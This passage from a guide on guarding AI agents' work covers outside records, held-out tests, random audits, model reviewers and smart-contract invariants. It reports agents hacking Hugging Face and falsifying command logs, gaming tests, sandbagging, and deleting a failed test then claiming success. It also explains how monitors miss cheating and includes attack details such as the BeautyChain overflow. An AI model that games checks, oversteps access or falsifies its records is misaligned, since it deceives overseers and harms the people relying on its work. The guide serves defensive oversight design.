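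The shadow here is the one cast on a surface facing the sun. Suppose two 10-square-metre panels face the sun, one directly behind the other, in sunlight of 800 watts per square metre. At most 8 kilowatts can reach them, but a simulator that leaves out the shadow would calculate 16. The guard would have to calculate the shadow's area separately, because the simulator's calculation is faulty. The floating panels would pass this check because they collect only light that reaches them.

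Documented cases in which a conservation check caught an optimizer's exploit are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, who planted 15 faults in simulators, such as a wrong mass or a missing term in the equations of motion. Checks of known invariants located all 15 faults in noiseless data and 12 in slightly noisy data. Comparing a faulty simulator with a correct one from the same starting point also detected every fault, but it couldn't identify which physical constraint had failed. The researchers chose these faults themselves, whereas an optimizer might favour faults that the checks miss.

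Builders can look for exploits before an optimizer finds them. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), AI agents built 25 simulations for training robots, and another agent tried to break each one using only actions a robot could take. This second agent found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations.

The audits in that project also found a tilted pan that lost most of its sauce through its steel wall. Whether a conservation check would detect this depends on where the builder draws the boundary. If the leaked sauce still existed somewhere in the simulated kitchen, the total for the whole kitchen would balance. A check on the pan alone would expose the leak by comparing the sauce that left the pan with the sauce that went over the rim.

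## Adding evidence the agent did not produce

A guard is much harder to fool when some of the evidence it checks comes from people or systems the agent can't influence. A builder can start with outside records, then add held-out tests, random audits and model reviewers. For each check, the builder also has to decide what the agent learns from it and who may change the check, because a careless choice can undo the benefit.

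### Connect each identity to an outside record

The first task is to list the figures in each identity and note who can write them. In a bank reconciliation, the agent writes the ledger's cash balance, and the bank should supply its own balance. But if the agent downloads the bank statement and saves it in a folder it can edit, it can change both figures. Lu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overwrite raw data, so the guard should fetch the statement through its own read-only login and keep a copy that the agent cannot change.

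Auditors follow a similar rule. Under *International Standard on Auditing 505*, an auditor who asks a bank or customer to confirm a balance must control the request, including choosing whom to ask and having the reply sent directly to the auditor. At Parmalat, a forged confirmation passed a full audit, and the auditor learned of the forgery when the bank itself replied. Replies can take weeks, so confirmation suits a few large balances better than hundreds of small entries.

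*Three-way matching* compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice before the company pays. Suppose a factory orders 100 valves at $20 each, receives 90, and gets an invoice for 100. The order and invoice agree on $2,000, but the delivery record supports only $1,800, so the company withholds $200.

Matching an invoice to its order and delivery record works only if the agent can't write all three. Purchasing staff should approve the order, the warehouse should record the delivery, and the invoice should arrive in a mailbox that the agent can read but not edit. An agent that can create orders and mark them as delivered could pay an invented supplier.

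Services are harder to match because they leave no delivery record, so whoever used the service has to confirm it. A match also can't show whether the $40,000 repair bill belongs in Repairs or Equipment. One remedy is for the person ordering the work to record its purpose on the order before the agent sees the invoice. The guard can then compare the account with that purpose.

In engineering, the outside record can be a sensor that the guard reads directly. Ruling out every coordinated error takes at least one secured sensor per unknown quantity, which may cost too much. Plant operators can start by securing sensors for the quantities where an error would do the most harm, since each well-placed sensor removes one dimension of undetectable error.

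### Keep some tests held out, and replace them

A held-out test becomes less useful each time its result influences the work. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs, each of which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a developer picks the one that passes the most of 50 held-out tests. If the programs' errors are independent, the winner will pass about 97% of the tests on average but will still be right 90% of the time. Its score overstates its accuracy because the developer used the same tests to choose it.

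The agent should develop and select its work using the visible tests, and the guard should run the held-out tests once, at the end. If a held-out test fails and the agent learns why, that test should move to the visible set and a new held-out test should replace it.

Tests are easy to replace when a program can calculate the right answer. A guard for the leap-year function can pick new years at random after the agent submits its code, so the agent cannot find them in advance. Most business software has no such program, so someone has to write new tests from the specification. A person who did not write the visible tests is less likely to repeat the mistakes in them. AI-written tests often fail on correct code, so each new test needs to be tried first on a solution known to be right.

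An accounting team can instead keep an accountant's completed books for a few past months where the agent can't see them, ask the agent to close those months from the original documents, and compare the results. The team has to add new months as it uses up the old ones, especially if it corrects the agent's instructions after each comparison.

### Audit a random sample down to the source documents

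Automatic checks cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. A random audit can reveal other errors, because a person traces an entry back to the invoice, contract or delivery record and checks whether it is right.

Several rules in *International Standard on Auditing 530* work well for agents. Every item in the population must have a chance of being selected for the sample. If the auditor can't test an item against its evidence or in another suitable way, it counts as an error, so a missing invoice doesn't help an agent pass. The auditor must also investigate the cause of each error and use the errors in the sample to estimate those in the whole population.

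Tracing ledger entries to documents finds invented transactions and wrong accounts, but it can't find a missing entry, because there is nothing in the ledger to select. To find omissions, the auditor also has to start with documents such as delivery records and look for each one in the ledger.

Audits may also deter cheating, under conditions that Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out with an economic model. The agent in the model can break a rule and then spend effort on hiding the evidence. In simplified form, an audit deters it when

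chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds surviving evidence × penalty ≥ net gain from breaking the rule

Suppose an agent in training gains 10 points by cheating, an audit would find the evidence half the time, and the penalty is 1,000 points. Auditing 2% of its work is enough to cancel the expected gain, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, the chance of finding it falls to zero and no penalty is large enough.

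The agent also must not know in advance which work the auditor will check. A large penalty means that rare audits are enough, but it also means the agent gains more from knowing which work will be audited. The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after the agent has submitted its work and can no longer edit it.

An expected audit can make matters worse if the agent can alter its records. Gans and Holden discuss an incident in July 2026 in which agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many already had the answers by unauthorized means. They kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some developed ways to falsify the record of their commands.

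The model is theoretical, and its penalties work through training, which a business that buys an agent usually doesn't control. Gans and Holden also point out that a nominal penalty may not change what an agent prefers to do. For most businesses, the dependable benefit of random audits is measuring the error rate.

### Add model reviewers, and measure their mistakes

An AI model can read far more of an agent's work than a person can. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI reviewers and spent roughly $400,000. It warned that one reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

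The best evidence on accuracy comes from agent transcripts that people had labelled. METR (2025) found that its best reviewers caught around 80% to 90% of the bad runs while flagging 5% of the good ones. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts.

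These rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because serious cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 sessions involve cheating, and a reviewer catches 80% of it with a 5% false-alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 16 | 4 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 |

Only a quarter of the 65 flagged sessions involve cheating, but a person can still find 16 of the 20 cases by reading those 65 sessions instead of all 1,000. The reviewer misses the other four, and Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers aren't suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case.

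They consider reviewers extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The standard correction for a reviewer's errors is

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate were really 6%, the same 6.5% flag rate would imply a true rate of only 0.7%. When misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

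Published detection and false-alarm rates are a poor substitute for measuring a reviewer on one's own transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. At the same cutoff, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. For the four strongest models with complete results, the share of cheating caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in long transcripts with tool use than in the other examples. Those transcripts also differed in their tasks and types of cheating, so length and tool use may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a builder should expect a reviewer to do worse on an agent's long sessions than on short answers.

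The reviewers in that study could use facts about the task's environment only if the transcript included them. This is a serious limitation for bookkeeping, where a transcript can look reasonable even though the agent invented an invoice. A reviewer with its own access to the bank feed, orders and delivery records can check the agent's claims as well as its reasoning.

Reviewing one session at a time also misses failures that are visible only across many transcripts, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. For example, an agent might split a $30,000 payment into six payments of $5,000, each in a separate session and below the amount that requires approval. A monthly total for each supplier would reveal this.

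Developers can accidentally train reviewers to exaggerate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded a reviewer for how concerning its findings were, then for identifying behaviour they had planted in other models. The reviewer learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they also had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. A developer who tests a reviewer only on known cheating could easily choose one that flags almost everything.

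### Decide what the agent can see, retry and refuse

Zhong and colleagues measured how the rules around a check affect cheating, using the coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. They also ran the original, solvable tasks to see how much each rule reduced performance.

| Rule | Cheating on impossible tasks | Honest work on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Gets worse |
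| Make the tests read-only | Falls, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Recovers most of what hiding the tests lost |
| Allow repeated submissions with feedback | Rises from 33% to 38% on average | Pass rate rises from 80% to 83% |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | Falls from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1 | Gets slightly worse |

The result for hidden tests partly reflects how the study counts cheating. The study counts an agent as cheating only if it passes, and an agent can hardly match a wrong expected value it has never seen. Hiding the tests makes cheating much harder, but the study can't show whether the agents became less willing to try.

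Making tests read-only stops an agent from editing them, but it can still find ways to cheat. On one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 defined a new type of value that counted as equal to any string, so both comparisons passed without a change to the test file. The guard should therefore test with held-out cases even if the agent can't edit the visible ones. It should also restore its own copy of the visible tests before running them, as Zhong and colleagues did.

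**Feedback** should tell the agent enough to fix a real fault without showing it how to pass the check. Naming the requirement that failed is usually safer than giving the expected value. In bookkeeping, giving models a list of differences improved their balance sheets but made them less likely to flag contradictory documents.

Retries should be limited and recorded. Outputs that pass on later attempts are less reliable, so an auditor can sample them more heavily, as long as the overall error estimate weights each group by its share of all passing outputs.

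**Permission to change the check** should belong to someone other than the agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. A guard can catch this by comparing the tests that ran with a list the agent can't edit. Tests are sometimes wrong, so the agent needs a way to propose corrections for a person to approve or reject. The guard should also treat a check that did not run as a failure, because otherwise an agent could pass the bank reconciliation by breaking the connection to the bank.

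**Permission to stop** is easy to add and very effective for at least some models. In the experiment, the agent could end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. Gans and Holden's model helps explain why this matters in training. If stopping earns no reward and an agent caught cheating forfeits only the reward for the task, an agent that can't solve the task honestly loses nothing by trying to cheat. A developer can fix this by rewarding the agent for stopping, but only when the task really is impossible, because rewarding every stop would teach the agent to give up on hard tasks.

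### Runtime checks tested against real attacks

Smart contracts provide rare evidence of how well runtime checks work against real attackers. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves digital money. If one of its checks fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. Past transactions are public, so researchers can replay a theft and see whether a new check would have stopped it.

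*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Trace2Inv, a tool that uses a contract's past transactions to fill in 23 templates for checks. The researchers applied it to 42 contracts hit by 27 attacks that each caused a loss of more than $300,000. The tool derived limits from the first 70% of each contract's history, and the researchers tested those limits on the rest of the history and on the attack.

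Many of these "invariants" are limits based on past activity, such as the largest withdrawal so far. They aren't strictly invariants, because an honest customer may make a larger withdrawal. The table shows the strongest checks. *Gas* is the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain measures and charges for computing. The third column shows whether the researchers thought an attacker who knew about the check could still make money.

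| Check | Attacks blocked, out of 27 | Blocked even if the attacker knows the check | Honest transactions rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Limit the gas available at the start | 18 | 0 | 2.4% |
| B. Limit the values used to calculate transfers | 18 | 12 | 1.6% |
| C. Limit the tokens withdrawn at once | 17 | 12 | 0.4% |
| D. Accept calls only from users, not from other contracts | 15 | 15 | 0.2% |
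| E. Limit the gas used | 15 | 15 | 2.6% |
| F. Forbid a deposit and withdrawal by the same user in one block | 11 | 10 | 0% |
| Require D, E and B | 23 | 20 | 3.99% |
| Require D, and either F or B | 20 | 18 | 0.28% |

Check A tied for the most attacks blocked, so a builder who tested guards only on old attacks might have chosen it. But it would be almost useless against an informed attacker, who could evade it by supplying less gas.

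No combination both blocked 23 attacks and kept the rate of false rejections to 0.28%. On 10,000 honest transactions, the strictest combination would reject about 399, compared with 28 for the one with the 0.28% rate. That many extra rejections are hard to justify for stopping three more attacks out of 27, unless the money at risk is very large. The extra gas hardly matters to the choice. On the four contracts where Chen and colleagues estimated it, the checks added at most 0.68% to the gas used, assuming an optimized version of check F.

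These results probably overstate the protection against new attacks, because Chen and colleagues chose the best combinations using the same 27 attacks. They also expected a planned Ethereum upgrade to let attackers bypass check D completely, because the check depended on how Ethereum worked in 2024. A guard therefore needs new tests whenever the system around it changes.

Rejections are also worth investigating. Two of the transactions that first looked like false alarms turned out to be unreported thefts.

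In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied 28 attacks and then wrote a check by hand for each, and the checks blocked all 28. They left out 25 other attacks for which they could not write a successful check. The result shows that a suitable check existed for each of the 28, but not that a developer would have thought of it beforehand. Three automatic tools together found only 2 of the 28 checks.

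The largest loss came from a contract called BeautyChain, which let a user pay several people the same amount. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and then checked that the user had enough to cover the total. An attacker entered two recipients and an amount of 2^255. The contract's arithmetic starts again from zero at 2^256, so the total came out as zero and the payment passed the check. The check relied on a total that the attacker could manipulate. The new check rejects any amount that would bring the total to 2^256 or more.

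Rules about ledgers, supply and conservation stopped only 6 of the 28 attacks. Stopping the others required different rules, such as limits on prices or on who could call a function.

Bobadilla and colleagues also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see what the checks would have disrupted. The result was the same for 98.3% of them and different for 1.4%, and the rest were inconclusive. But two contracts supplied 93% of the transactions, and in all the other contracts together, the checks changed the result of 19%. Some of those changes were desirable, such as stopping earlier thefts, but about 12% were rejections or other disruption of legitimate use. In one contract, the check rejected 88 of 93 earlier transactions because it did not allow for a program that did routine maintenance.

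A company can test a bookkeeping guard the same way before switching it on, by replaying a year of approved entries and counting how many the guard rejects. It should count rejections separately for each kind of entry, because thousands of routine card payments could hide that the guard rejects nearly every payroll run.

### A worked acceptance record for a monthly close

An acceptance record gives the evidence for accepting an agent's work. This invented example covers the factory's books for October, when the agent posted 1,200 entries totaling $2.4 million. Before the audit, the owner set the limit on undetected error at $75,000 for internal reports and $30,000 for accounts sent to the factory's lender.

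| Item | October record |
|---|---|
| Checks passed | Debits equal credits; opening balances match September; ledger cash reconciles with the bank; goods purchases match orders and deliveries |
| Attempts | Passed on the third attempt; the first two failed the bank reconciliation |
| Source of cash | Bank feed, read directly by the guard |
| Source of sales and purchases | Orders approved by staff; warehouse records; customer and supplier documents |
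| Source of payroll | Payroll company's report |
| Figure with no outside source | Agent's $18,000 estimate of warranty costs; the controller (head of accounting) reviewed the calculation |
| Large entries audited | All 20 entries of $15,000 or more, worth $900,000 |
| Other entries audited | Random sample of 100 from the remaining 1,180, worth $1.5 million |
| Search for omissions | 100 random warehouse records traced to the ledger; none missing |
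| Model reviewer | Flagged 12 of 200 sessions; a person found no errors in them |
| Errors found | One large entry ($40,000) and one sampled entry ($1,800), both repairs recorded as equipment |
| Cause and correction | Agent treated every bill from one supplier as equipment; a search found four more, worth $6,200; staff corrected all six |
| Stopped by the agent | One invoice with an expired tax exemption; a person resolved it |
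| Overrides | Controller accepted a $2,400 deposit missing from the October bank statement; it appeared on November 2 |
| Bound on remaining error | About $63,000 in the smaller entries, with 95% confidence |
| Decision | Accepted for internal reports, but not for the lender |

After the agent had finished, the auditor sampled the smaller entries by dollar amount. The auditor listed them, picked a random starting dollar among the first 15,000, and then took every 15,000th dollar after it. The entry containing each chosen dollar went into the sample, so a $3,000 entry was ten times as likely to be included as a $300 one.

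Each sampled entry stands for $15,000 of the ledger. One entirely wrong entry therefore gives a best estimate of $15,000 in errors, but the true amount could be higher. The 95% upper bound is

$15,000 × factor

where the factor is 3.00 if the auditor finds no errors, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. One error gives a bound of about $71,000. Staff then corrected $8,000 of errors among the smaller entries, which leaves $63,000.

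The bound holds only if the auditor judged every sampled entry correctly. It also leaves out missing entries, which the warehouse sample covers. Finding no missing entries for 100 sampled records gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of warehouse records lack one. The sample does not cover services, which never pass through the warehouse.

At five minutes per item, checking the 20 large entries, 100 smaller ones and 100 warehouse records takes about 18 hours. To meet the lender's limit, the auditor could draw a new sample of 300 from the corrected entries, each standing for $5,000. The bound would be $15,000 with no errors and about $24,000 with one, but two errors would raise it to $31,500, just over the limit. The larger sample would take another 25 hours.
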